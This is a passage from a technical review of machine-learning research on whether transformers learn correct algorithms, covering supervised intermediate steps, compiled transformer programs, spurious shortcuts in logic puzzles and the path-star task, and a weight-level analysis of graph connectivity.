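An inductive scratchpad fixed this. When the model writes a new state, masking hides everything except the question and the latest state, and the positions are renumbered. In the cycle task, the state is just the current node, so the tenth step has the same form as the twentieth. With this scratchpad, the model completed the longer searches. With similar scratchpads, models trained on parity for up to 30 bits worked on up to 50 or 55, and models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits worked on up to 20. Another format extended addition from 4 digits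 to 26, but it required a less natural layout with random tokens in the input.

These gains also depend on the designer knowing that the task breaks down into repeated steps and knowing what each state must contain.

### What supervised steps guarantee

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that supervising intermediate steps can make any efficiently computable function learnable. They begin with subset parity, where the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of d/2 of the d input bits. The learner has to identify that subset.

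With 32 bits there are about 601 million possible subsets of 16. A model that has found 15 of the right bits but not the last one gives the correct answer on exactly half of all strings, which is no better than chance. Finding most of the right bits therefore doesn't lower the loss.

Wies and colleagues add labels for smaller parities. They split the 16 hidden bits into eight pairs, and the training data include the parity of each pair, then each group of four, then each group of eight, and finally all 16, for a total of 15 labels. The label for a pair depends on only two bits, and there are 496 possible pairs among 32 bits, so the learner can find each parity separately.

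"Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks" studies the problem of learning the parity of an unknown subset of d input bits. It proves that a simple recurrent network trained by stochastic gradient descent, with labels for the intermediate parities, reaches any desired accuracy after a number of updates polynomial in d. Without those labels, gradient descent on the loss averaged over all inputs needs exponentially many updates. That negative result does not extend to all stochastic training, because some forms of it can learn parities from specially designed starting weights.

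During training the network is given the correct earlier steps, but in use it works from its own output, so mistakes could build up. The proof bounds the final error rate by adding up the error rates of the individual steps. If each of the 15 steps is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

The theorem does not cover transformers, but an experiment suggests that the extra labels help them in the same way. A transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, learned 32-bit subset parity easily with the labels but made no progress in more than two million training steps without them.

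Wies and colleagues extend the theorem to all functions computable in polynomial time by turning each function into a circuit of polynomial size. The training sequence lists the output of every gate in order. Each gate's output depends on only a few earlier values, so it is easy to learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from inputs and answers alone.

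*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves a similar result for an even simpler model, which scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the earlier ones. Such a linear model can't compute the exclusive or of two bits x and y (1 if exactly one of them is 1) in one step, but it can do so in two. It first writes an extra token z, which is 1 if x + y ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise, and then answers 1 if x + y − 2z ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise. For the input 1, 1, it writes z = 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the answer is 0. A longer chain of such steps can reproduce a whole circuit, and known algorithms learn each linear step efficiently.

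Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a task requires its length complexity. Using fewer tokens can make learning harder. If one step handles the parity of up to k bits instead of two, a chain for n bits needs only about n/k tokens, but each step becomes exponentially harder to learn with standard gradient methods as k grows.

Malach trained a 775-million-parameter network with no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers, using fully worked calculations. It got 96.9 per cent of new problems exactly right. A 70-million-parameter transformer trained on the same kind of data got only 72 per cent of the individual digits right, though Malach notes that a larger transformer might do better.

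If a linear model can learn any efficient algorithm from worked steps, these theorems are poor evidence that the transformer architecture is responsible for the success. Most of the success comes from the steps. They also change the condition in P3, because the data must now be consistent with the steps of algorithm A as well as its answers. In both theorems, someone must already know a circuit for the function and write out its intermediate values for every example. For subset parity, that person must know the hidden subset, which is what the learner is supposed to discover. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that with such full knowledge there is no need to train a model, except perhaps to build representations useful for other tasks.

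### Comparing compiled programs with trained models

In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) compare the solutions that training finds with ones they know exist. ALTA is a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Its programs mostly use transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, and don't need a chain of thought.

One of their parity programs passes a running result from left to right. In each layer, one more position takes the result from its left neighbour and flips it if its own bit is 1. For the string 1, 0, 1, the positions hold 1, 1, 0 after two layers, and the final 0 means the number of 1s is even. Another program needs only one layer. Attention counts the 1s, and the feed-forward network has a separate rule for each possible count, giving whether it is odd or even.

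To check what a model can learn from a training set, Shaw and colleagues remove every part of a program that makes no difference on the training examples. They prove that if a part can be removed, the data don't determine some of the corresponding weights, even when the training signal includes every internal step of the program. If nothing can be removed, the program's weights are a local optimum of the training loss, but training still might not reach it.

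They applied this test to strings of up to 20 bits, then checked the reduced programs on strings of 21 to 40.

| Parity program | Layers needed | Where the reduced program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right, with a label for each absolute position | grows with the string | strings longer than those in training |
| Left to right, with relative positions | grows with the string | nowhere |
| Count the 1s, then look up odd or even | one | strings with more 1s than any in training |

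Shaw and colleagues then trained models to imitate the internal steps of each program, and the models failed in the same places as the reduced programs. When they trained on answers alone, every transformer version they tried behaved like the counting program. These models handled some longer strings, but not strings with more 1s than they had seen in training. Some versions had enough layers to run the left-to-right program with relative positions, which would have worked on strings with as many symbols as the model had layers.

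The data were consistent with both programs, so this is a clear case in which the architecture could represent a better algorithm but training produced a worse one. The worse program, counting, needs the fewest layers, but its reduced version has 31 rules, while the relative left-to-right program has seven. The trained models match the counting program in behaviour, but this doesn't prove that they count internally.

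SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, gave a similar result. An ALTA program solves every example, using up to 512 layers for the longest. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers with up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers, but all of them did poorly on the difficult test sets, and adding layers didn't help. Extra depth did help Merrill and Sabharwal's trained models, so having enough layers for an algorithm matters only if the model learns to use them.

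### Algorithmic capture

A fixed test at one or two larger sizes can't show whether a model has learned a procedure for all sizes. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, propose a stricter standard that still allows a little retraining. A transformer captures a task if, for any small error rate δ, there are fixed numbers T₀, P₀ and C₀ such that the following works for every size T above T₀:

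1. Train the model on P₀ examples of size up to T₀.
2. Fine-tune it on C₀ log(T/T₀) further examples of size up to T.
3. The model then solves more than a fraction 1 − δ of the problems of size T.

If doubling the size from 10 to 20 takes 100 extra examples, the budget is 200 extra examples for size 40 and 1,000 for size 10,240. Davidovich and Ringel allow this small budget because attention spreads out over longer inputs, so a model with the right procedure may still need adjusting. A budget that grew much faster would let the model learn the task from scratch at each size.

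In their experiments, transformers appeared to capture sorting and the induction task, which requires finding an earlier copy of the current token and reporting what followed it. On average, they also captured searching for a three-token string, although individual runs varied. They did not appear to capture shortest path, maximum flow through a network, or parsing with a context-free grammar. Models with 40 layers still failed on the two graph problems. The tests only cover sizes up to some limit, so they provide evidence of capture rather than proof.

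Davidovich and Ringel argue that transformers are biased towards procedures with low computational cost. They study the limit of infinite width, where the network can represent essentially any function, so limited expressivity can't explain a failure. In a standard version of this limit, the trained model's output follows a formula based on the input's similarity to the training examples. They show how to estimate that output in a time that grows only slightly faster than T³. If the model captures a task, this estimate is an algorithm for the task with that running time, so the model can't capture any task that needs substantially more time on typical inputs. With a further assumption about how closely finite networks approach the limit, the bound falls to just above T².

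The T² bound predicts the failure on grammar parsing, but neither bound explains the failures on graphs. Breadth-first search finds a shortest path among T nodes in at most about T² steps, which both bounds allow. Davidovich and Ringel acknowledge this and call for tighter bounds. So far, they have shown that infinite width doesn't make algorithms that take too many steps learnable in their sense, but not that training prefers the one with fewer steps when two algorithms are within the limit.

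### Learning from answers alone

Some theorems do guarantee learning without any supplied steps. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, derive one from C-RASP, the counting language that predicted training results so well for Altabaa and colleagues. They imagine a small "teacher" transformer that runs a C-RASP program and a larger "student" that learns from the teacher's answers. The student can contain a copy of the teacher if M of its weights have suitable values. If each weight can take Q values, the number of examples that is enough is

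N ≥ (M log Q + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the error rate and δ is the chance that learning fails.

For instance, if M is 1,000 and Q is 16, about 278,000 examples are enough for an error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. M grows in proportion to the student's depth times its width, whereas the number of weights grows with depth times width squared. Ignoring constant factors, a 12-layer model of width 768 has an M of about 9,000 and about seven million weights. Learning to check whether brackets are balanced, which has a short C-RASP program, therefore takes far fewer examples than you would expect from the model's size.

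However, the learner in this theorem draws all the weights at random, rather than using gradients, and redraws them until they fit every example. In the example above, the guaranteed chance of drawing a copy of the teacher is only about 1 in 10¹²⁰⁴. The bound therefore answers the objection to P3 that the examples may be too few to single out a good solution, but not the objection that the search may take too long. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call their bounds preliminary.

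Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, prove that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent on the outputs of certain teacher models learns to reproduce them. Each teacher averages the inputs at a fixed set of positions and then applies a simple transformation. One example is a single round of message passing on a graph in which every node has the same number of neighbours. The transformer recovers both the positions and the transformation, and its excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T training steps.

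The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, unlimited data, and attention that depends only on position. The graph is also the same in every example, so the model learns one fixed set of neighbours instead of a method for reading new graphs. Within these limits, P3 holds without intermediate steps being supplied. The task avoids the difficulty of the cycle task because each neighbour contributes separately to the average. A model that has found only some neighbours predicts better than one that has found none, so gradient training can find the rest.

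## Shortcuts that fit the training data

The cycle task is hard to learn because it gives gradient training almost no signal to start from. In most tasks, by contrast, many rules lower the loss, and some are much simpler than the algorithm that produced the labels. A shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on the training distribution but not on all valid inputs. It often relies on a spurious feature, which is a property of the input that correlates with the answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. The degree rule for connectivity relies on such a feature. Shortcuts can come from the data, the training objective or the architecture.

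### A logic task with known weights

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained BERT on logic puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle has facts, rules and a query that is either true or false. Suppose the fact is "Alice is happy" and the rules are "if happy, kind", "if happy and kind, calm" and "if rich, proud". The query "calm" is true, because the first rule gives "kind" and the second then gives "calm". The query "proud" is false, because nothing proves "rich". Each puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and takes at most six steps to solve.

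Forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats until nothing new follows. Zhang and colleagues constructed weights that make BERT do this. The first layer parses the text and later layers carry out one step each. A model with n layers can handle n − 2 steps. Their 12-layer version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, so BERT has more depth than SimpleLogic requires.

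They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on puzzles generated by one of two methods. The rule-priority method picks facts and rules at random, then works out the answer. The label-priority method first decides which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that agree. Both methods can generate every puzzle in SimpleLogic, but with different frequencies. Each dataset had 560,000 puzzles, divided equally among depths from zero to six steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new puzzles.

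| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of both datasets gave high scores on that mixture, but on a slightly altered label-priority set with more alternative proofs, accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

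Forward chaining gives the right answer however a puzzle was generated, so Zhang and colleagues conclude from BERT's scores that the model had not learned to reason. The scores do show that BERT had not learned a fully correct method, but they are weaker evidence that it learned nothing about deduction. The model trained on rule-priority puzzles still solved 96 per cent of three-step label-priority puzzles.

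### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more statements provable but can never make a provable one unprovable, so puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the rule-priority data, the answer was "true" for 49.9 per cent of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80. The number of rules is still a spurious feature, because even a puzzle with 80 rules may have none that leads to the query.

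This correlation comes from logic itself, so better sampling doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues also found it in label-priority puzzles and in puzzles drawn uniformly from all of SimpleLogic. Its exact shape differs between distributions, so a model that relies on it makes mistakes when the distribution changes.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer, "On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" discarded puzzles until half the answers were "true" at every rule count up to 80. On puzzles needing six reasoning steps, the model trained on the original data scored 95.5 per cent on ordinary rule-priority puzzles but 88.3 per cent on the balanced ones. The balanced puzzles came from the same generator, so the model must have been using the number of rules or something closely tied to it.

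Balancing the rule count in the training puzzles raised accuracy on six-step label-priority puzzles from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent. This closed only about a quarter of the gap to a model trained on label-priority puzzles, which scored 99.0 per cent on the same test.

Other features that help predict the answer remain. More facts make "true" more likely, while rules with more conditions make it less likely because they apply less often. Combining features can improve the prediction. Among rule-priority puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8 per cent of answers were "true". This rose to 97.5 per cent for puzzles that also had an average rule length within a narrow range, and to 99.1 per cent for those that also had exactly 58 rules.

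Balancing such groups requires generating many more puzzles. If only 2.5 per cent of a group's answers are "false" and half should be, keeping the group the same size takes 0.5/0.025 = 20 times as many. For the group defined by all three features, the factor is about 56. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to remove all such features, many of which may be unknown. But their estimate applies to generating puzzles at random and throwing most of them away. It doesn't rule out building puzzles in which the features are balanced from the start.

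### Matched pairs and deeper models

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, built such puzzles by making near-copies with the opposite answer. To make a false query true, their program adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion, so the rule count doesn't change. To make a true query false, it removes rules or facts until the proof fails, usually replacing each with one that doesn't restore the proof.

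Vompa and Tammet distinguish superficial features, such as the number of rules, from structural ones, which depend on how the parts of the puzzle relate to each other. Adding the near-copies to the rule-priority data cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019, and the correlation for the number of rules that conclude the query from 0.486 to 0.131. But the correlation for the ratio of rules to facts, which they class as structural, only moved from −0.139 to −0.100. They also warn that a model might learn to recognise the near-copies and treat them differently.

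Vompa and Tammet also corrected a bias in how earlier work measured difficulty. The number of steps for a false query depends on the search method. Earlier work balanced the queries by backward search depth, which left most false ones shallow under forward search, so a model could use depth as a clue to the answer. Vompa and Tammet balanced the data by forward depth instead.

The models were small decoders that had to answer without a chain of thought. They were trained on rule-priority puzzles of up to six steps and tested on both rule-priority and label-priority puzzles. An eight-layer model trained without the near-copies scored 87.9 per cent on rule-priority puzzles and 56.8 per cent on label-priority ones. With the near-copies, it scored 55.7 and 58.2 per cent. The near-copies weakened the shortcuts and made the data a better guide to the correct algorithm, but gradient training still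 didn't find it, and the model did barely better than guessing even on the distribution it was trained on.

Two other changes made the task learnable. One let every position attend to the whole puzzle, not just earlier positions. The other trained the same network to write out proofs as well as to answer directly. A mask hid the written proof from the direct answer, so the network still had to reach that answer without intermediate tokens. With both changes and the near-copies, the eight-layer model scored 98.4 per cent on rule-priority puzzles and 85.7 per cent on label-priority ones. Joint training on proofs helped most, adding an average of 18.9 points on label-priority puzzles across the combinations tested.

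Adding layers then closed most of the remaining gap between answering directly and answering with a chain of thought. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on label-priority puzzles with up to 30 adjectives.

| Layers | Direct, up to 6 steps | Chain of thought, up to 6 steps | Direct, 7 to 12 steps | Chain of thought, 7 to 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
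| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

On proofs of up to six steps, the lengths covered by training, a deep enough model did as well answering directly as with a chain of thought. On longer proofs the chain of thought did better, even at 128 layers. Extra layers helped only when the models also trained on proofs. Without proofs in training, direct accuracy on label-priority puzzles was 65.6 per cent with eight layers, 53.9 per cent with 16 and 61.6 per cent with 32.

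Vompa and Tammet's trained models needed many more layers than expressivity requires. The hand-built weights of Zhang and colleagues solve six-step puzzles with eight layers, while the trained models needed 48 before their direct answers reliably matched a chain of thought at every depth up to six. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, and Vompa and Tammet's decoders had no feed-forward networks. Vompa and Tammet say they can't fully explain why so many layers were necessary.

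These results are good evidence that a model can learn deduction that carries over to another distribution. But someone had to supply the worked proofs, as with the supervised steps studied by Wies and colleagues. The input also marked each adjective as a fact, a condition or a conclusion, which a model would otherwise have to work out from the text.

Vompa and Tammet also tested open language models with around 30 billion parameters, without training them on the puzzles. On label-priority puzzles with two or more steps, the models' direct answers were no better than guessing. With a chain of thought, Qwen 3 scored above 90 per cent on both kinds of puzzle.

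### A shortcut created by the training objective

Language models usually train with teacher forcing, meaning they receive the correct earlier tokens as input when predicting the next one. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a graph problem in which teacher forcing itself creates a shortcut.

The graph in their path-star task has several arms that meet at a start node. The model receives a shuffled list of edges, the start node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. For example, take a star with start node m and three arms:

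- m → k → t → b
- m → r → d → h
- m → f → p → w

If the goal is h, the answer is m, r, d, h. The start node is easy to predict because the question contains it. During training, the model predicts the remaining nodes as follows.

| Node to predict | Correct nodes already supplied | Edges leaving the last supplied node |
|---|---|---|
| r | m | m → k, m → r, m → f |
| d | m, r | r → d |
| h | m, r, d | d → h |

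To predict d or h, the model only has to find the one edge that leaves the previous node. This doesn't work for r, because three edges leave m. To choose the right one, the model has to work back from the goal before it writes the node after m, finding that d leads to h and r leads to d.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model first learns to follow edges, because this is so simple. The loss on d and h then falls almost to zero, so those nodes no longer provide a training signal about the whole path. Only r could still provide a signal for learning to work backwards, and a model that guesses among the three arms has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, on that node.

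Learning from r alone is difficult because every backward step has to be right. If the model could use any of c operations at each of l steps, it might have to search through cˡ combinations before the loss falls, or 10,000 for ten operations and four steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions about how the learner searches. Subset parity is difficult in a similar way, because finding most of the hidden bits doesn't lower the loss.

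Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 stars of the same shape with different node labels. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. But on new stars with d arms, they found the right path about once in d attempts, the rate expected from picking an arm at random. To check that the models were following edges, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the start node as the first step. In most settings, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

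BERT's shortcuts on SimpleLogic still gave high scores on the training distribution, but edge following doesn't, because it works only if the model is given the correct first node.

Reversing the answer solved the problem. If the model writes h, d, r, m, it can find each node by following one edge backwards, and even small models trained from scratch learned to do this. But the reversed task is easier to compute as well as easier to learn, so a model's success on it doesn't prove that the same network could do all the backward steps internally before writing r.

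Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing all the correct earlier nodes with a dummy symbol during training, so the model had no previous node to follow. This worked on some of the easier stars. In the run they examined node by node, the model learned nodes nearer the goal first, which suggests it was working backwards.

### How changed supervision makes the task learnable

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) showed that transformers can express solutions to the task by giving programs for it in RASP, a language whose programs translate into transformers. One program works for decoders with shuffled edges. The simplest programs need a number of layers proportional to the arm length, but a more complicated one for encoders needs only logarithmically many.

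Frydenlund then trained small models on two million star graphs with two to five arms, repeating each experiment 11 times. Decoders failed on the original task in every run. They also failed when they had to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to predict by following edges. So the first node alone is too weak a training signal, and edge following doesn't directly block the model from learning it. This is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's view that edge following does harm by removing the signal from the later nodes.

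The order of the input also mattered. When Frydenlund put the question before the graph and kept the edges of each arm together and in order, decoders learned the task in every run. But they may have used another shortcut. In that order, the first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list, so a model can find it by counting positions, without tracing the arm.

Overfitting was another obstacle. With 100 possible labels and two arms of five nodes each, counting the shared start node in both, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations of star and goal. The training data therefore almost never contains the same star with two different goals, so the model can fit it using chance correlations between other nodes and the answer. Frydenlund added copies of each star with different goals, which make these correlations less useful. A model with a separate encoder then learned the original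 task in some runs, even with teacher forcing. A deeper encoder-only model, which trains by filling in hidden nodes, learned it in at least 10 of the 11 runs for each number of arms. Decoders still failed whenever the edges were fully shuffled.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports that decoders can learn the task with shuffled edges. The models had eight layers and trained on 100 million examples, with new stars generated throughout. Ordinary teacher forcing failed even on nine-node stars, but training succeeded when Frydenlund hid some of the correct earlier nodes or replaced them with random ones.

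In the example above, hiding r stops the model from finding d by following an edge from r. It can instead find d by working back one step from h, which is also the first step towards finding r. Hiding nodes therefore turns one hard problem into a series of easier ones. Another successful method changed the loss so that, at every step, the model had to rank all remaining nodes of the correct arm above all other nodes. Both methods became less reliable as the stars grew.

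Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that the same failure might affect more complex tasks, such as writing a story that opens with a conflict and gives the backstory later, which requires planning the backstory first. Frydenlund calls this conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because small changes make the path-star task learnable. Frydenlund's experiments refute the idea that decoders trained to predict the next token can't learn the task, but they don't show that ordinary training avoids similar failures on other tasks. Neither side tested story writing.

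Hiding a few input tokens during training determines whether the transformer learns backward search, even though the graphs and correct answers stay the same and backward search fits the data in both cases. P3 therefore has to specify the training objective as well as the architecture and the data.

### Parallel solutions to step-by-step tasks

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) use "shortcut" differently in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They study systems that move between a finite number of states as they read an input, such as a parity counter that switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1. Updating the state once per symbol takes a thousand successive steps for a thousand symbols, and a transformer has far fewer layers than that. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it gives the exact state at every position and its depth grows more slowly than the input length.

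Such solutions exist because a network can combine the effects of several symbols before it has computed the state. For example, in a building with three floors, U moves a lift up one floor and D moves it down one, unless it is already at the top or bottom. For the input UUDU, one part of the network can compute that UU always ends on floor 3, while another computes that DU takes floors 1, 2 and 3 to floors 2, 2 and 3. Combining the two results puts the lift on floor 3 from any starting floor.

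Each round of combining doubles the number of symbols covered, so a thousand symbols take about ten rounds, as in repeated squaring. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite-state system. Many systems, including parity, need only a constant number of layers. Two layers are enough for the lift, however many floors the building has, because attention can find the last time the lift reached the top or bottom. Tracking the order of five objects is probably an exception, because it is thought to be outside TC0.

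In experiments with a wide variety of such systems, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training produces shallow transformers that are almost perfect on the training distribution but brittle on other distributions and on longer inputs. Training transformers to write out the successive states, with attention biased towards recent tokens, led to more robust step-by-step solutions.

These parallel solutions are shortcuts in the ordinary sense only if they make mistakes. Combining the effects of symbols is a correct algorithm that differs from step-by-step updating as matrix powering differs from breadth-first search. If a model does this correctly, only the claim that it takes the same steps is false. The degree rule, by contrast, gives wrong answers on valid graphs of the same size as the training graphs.

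But the proofs concern exact solutions, and the trained models' errors on other distributions show that training can stop before reaching one. The counting program for parity that Shaw and colleagues studied shows how this could happen. In a string of 100 random bits, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65 about 99.8 per cent of the time. A network that had learned the lookup only for those counts would score almost perfectly on such strings, but could get a string with eighty 1s wrong. Counting is a sound method, but the learned rule would still be a shortcut because part of the lookup would be missing.

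Vompa and Tammet found signs that one trained model can use both parallel and step-by-step methods. They checked which layer of an eight-layer model was the first whose internal vectors revealed the correct answer. When every rule had a single condition, the answer usually appeared after a number of layers close to the logarithm of the number of steps. This would be possible if the model joined "if A, B" and "if B, C" into "if A, C", which is valid deduction and halves the length of the chain. Joining rules is much harder when every rule has three conditions, and in that case the answer appeared only after about as many layers as there were steps, as in forward chaining.

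## When training finds the connectivity algorithm

Graph connectivity is simpler than SimpleLogic, where nobody could list all the features that might have misled BERT. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Ye and colleagues express both the correct algorithm and the shortcut as parts of the same weight matrix in a simplified transformer, then work out which training graphs strengthen each part.

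### Near-perfect scores, then near zero

Two-layer transformers were trained on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each of the 190 possible edges was present with probability 0.08. The model received the adjacency matrix and had to predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joins them. Training used each of a billion graphs once, a tiny share of all possible graphs. The model then classified every pair correctly in almost all new graphs from the same distribution.

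Ye and colleagues then tested the model on two other kinds of graph with 20 nodes. One kind has two separate chains of ten nodes each. The other has two separate ten-node cliques, which are groups in which every node is joined to every other. The share of graphs where the model got every pair right fell to almost zero on both kinds. One wrong pair is enough to fail a graph, but the model's earlier scores on this measure were nearly perfect. An extensive search over training settings didn't help, and neither did adding layers.

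The test graphs are no larger than the training graphs and don't contain especially long paths. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine steps apart, and two layers can handle that distance.

### Why each layer triples the reach

The proof is about a disentangled transformer, a simplified design in which each layer writes its output next to its input instead of adding the two together. The starting state is h₀ = [I, A]. A is the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Row i therefore records which node it belongs to and which nodes are its neighbours. A layer with weight matrix W turns a state h into

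[h, (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h],

where n is the number of nodes and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The entries of h W hᵀ are attention scores between pairs of nodes, used without softmax. After the last layer, the model adds up all the n × n blocks of its state, and a positive entry for two nodes means "connected".

Now let W be the identity matrix. The attention scores are h₀h₀ᵀ = I + A², and multiplying them by h₀ gives the blocks I + A² and A + A³. With one layer, the output is therefore

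I + A + (I + A + A² + A³)/n.

Each entry of A³ is the number of three-step walks between two nodes, where a step may stay at the same node, so the entry is positive exactly when the nodes are at most three edges apart. The same is therefore true of each entry of the whole sum.

A path of five nodes shows this in numbers. The table gives the entries for node 1, at one end.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
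|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Output for n = 5 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Node 4 is three steps away and gets a small positive score from a single walk. Node 5 is four steps away and gets 0, so a one-layer model with these weights wrongly classifies the two ends as not connected.

One layer reaches three steps because attention matches two nodes and then collects the neighbours of the matched node. Nodes 1 and 3 have a positive attention score because both have node 2 as a neighbour. Attention then adds node 3's neighbours, including node 4, to node 1's row. In the second layer, each row covers distances of up to three, so two nodes match if they are up to six steps apart, and collecting the matched node's row adds three more. The highest power of A is now A⁹, and the ends of the five-node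 path get a positive score. L layers reach 3ᴸ steps. The algorithm is matrix powering, but each layer triples the reach, whereas the repeated squaring in the log-depth theorems doubles it.

No other nonnegative weights do better. Ye and colleagues prove that for any such weights, the model fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1, provided the graph can have enough nodes (23 are enough for two layers). If the model ever gives a positive score to two nodes in separate parts of a graph, later layers can't cancel the mistake, because no weights are negative. The mistake depends on only a few nodes and edges, so a separate chain of length 3ᴸ + 1 can be added to the graph without removing it. If the model never makes such a mistake, each layer can at most triple how far a row reaches, and the model fails to recognize that the two ends of the chain are connected. The capacity, which is the largest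 diameter that an L-layer model can handle without error, is therefore exactly 3ᴸ.

Trained models had the same limit, even though training allowed negative weights. Two-layer disentangled models were at least 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to nine steps apart and unreliable beyond that. With three layers, the limit was 27 steps. A standard two-layer transformer also became unreliable beyond nine steps.

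### The degree rule inside the weights

The identity weights are one solution that the theorist can write down. To find out what training does, Ye and colleagues first narrow down the weights it is likely to reach. Whether two nodes are connected doesn't depend on how anyone numbers the nodes. If every layer respects this symmetry and has no negative weights, each n × n block of W must have the form

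a·I + b·J,

where J is a matrix of 1s. In a model for 20 nodes, a block of 400 weights comes down to two numbers. Trained models started from random weights without this restriction and soon came close to the form anyway.

The two numbers have very different effects. In the block that compares the neighbours of one node with those of another, the I part contributes A·I·A = A², whose entry for nodes i and j is positive only if they are within two steps of each other. The J part contributes A·J·A, whose entry is dᵢdⱼ, where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i plus one. This product is large when both nodes have many neighbours, whether or not any path joins them. The degree rule from the toy case is a yes-or-no version of this product.

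In the graph made of two triangles, every node has two neighbours, or three counting itself. For nodes in different triangles, the entry of A² is 0 and the entry of A·J·A is 3 × 3 = 9. For nodes in different ten-node cliques, the A·J·A entry is 10 × 10 = 100. An average node in the training graphs has about 1.5 neighbours, so a typical product is only around 6. A model that relies even partly on J will therefore add far more to the score of two nodes in separate cliques than it did in training.

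The trained models contained both the I part and the J part, which helps explain their near-perfect training scores. A pure degree rule would get many sparse random graphs wrong, since they often contain a few small separate pieces. A model with both parts can use matrix powering for nearby nodes and degrees for distant ones.

### Why distant pairs favour the degree rule

Ye and colleagues tracked the two parts while training a one-layer model on graphs with eight nodes. For about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, both parts grew, because the model was still scoring connected pairs too low and both parts raise scores. After that, the I part kept growing and the J part shrank but didn't vanish.

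A formula explains the change. Let φ be the probability that the model assigns to "connected" for a given pair, and let D be the rate at which the pair's score rises when J gets more weight. The effect of that extra weight on the average loss is proportional to the average, over the training graphs, of

(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D · (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs).

If the result is positive, gradient descent reduces the weight on J. If it is negative, the weight grows.

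The factor (1 − φ)/φ determines how much a connected pair counts. If the model already gets the pair right, with φ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.01 and the pair hardly counts. At φ = 0.5 the factor is 1. If the model misses the pair badly, with φ = 0.01, the factor is 99, so the pair can offset 99 unconnected pairs with the same D. Early in training, most connected pairs have a low φ and J's weight grows. Once the I part has raised the scores of nearby pairs, the false connections made by J start to dominate and J's weight falls.

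Pairs beyond capacity never reach that stage. The I part can't raise their scores, so φ stays near its minimum unless J raises it. In a row of 20 nodes, for example, 55 of the 190 pairs are ten or more steps apart, and a two-layer model that uses only matrix powering gets all 55 wrong. Adding weight to J corrects them, and since every pair in that graph is connected, J makes no mistakes there. The loss falls when the model adopts the degree rule, because the model has no other method for those pairs.

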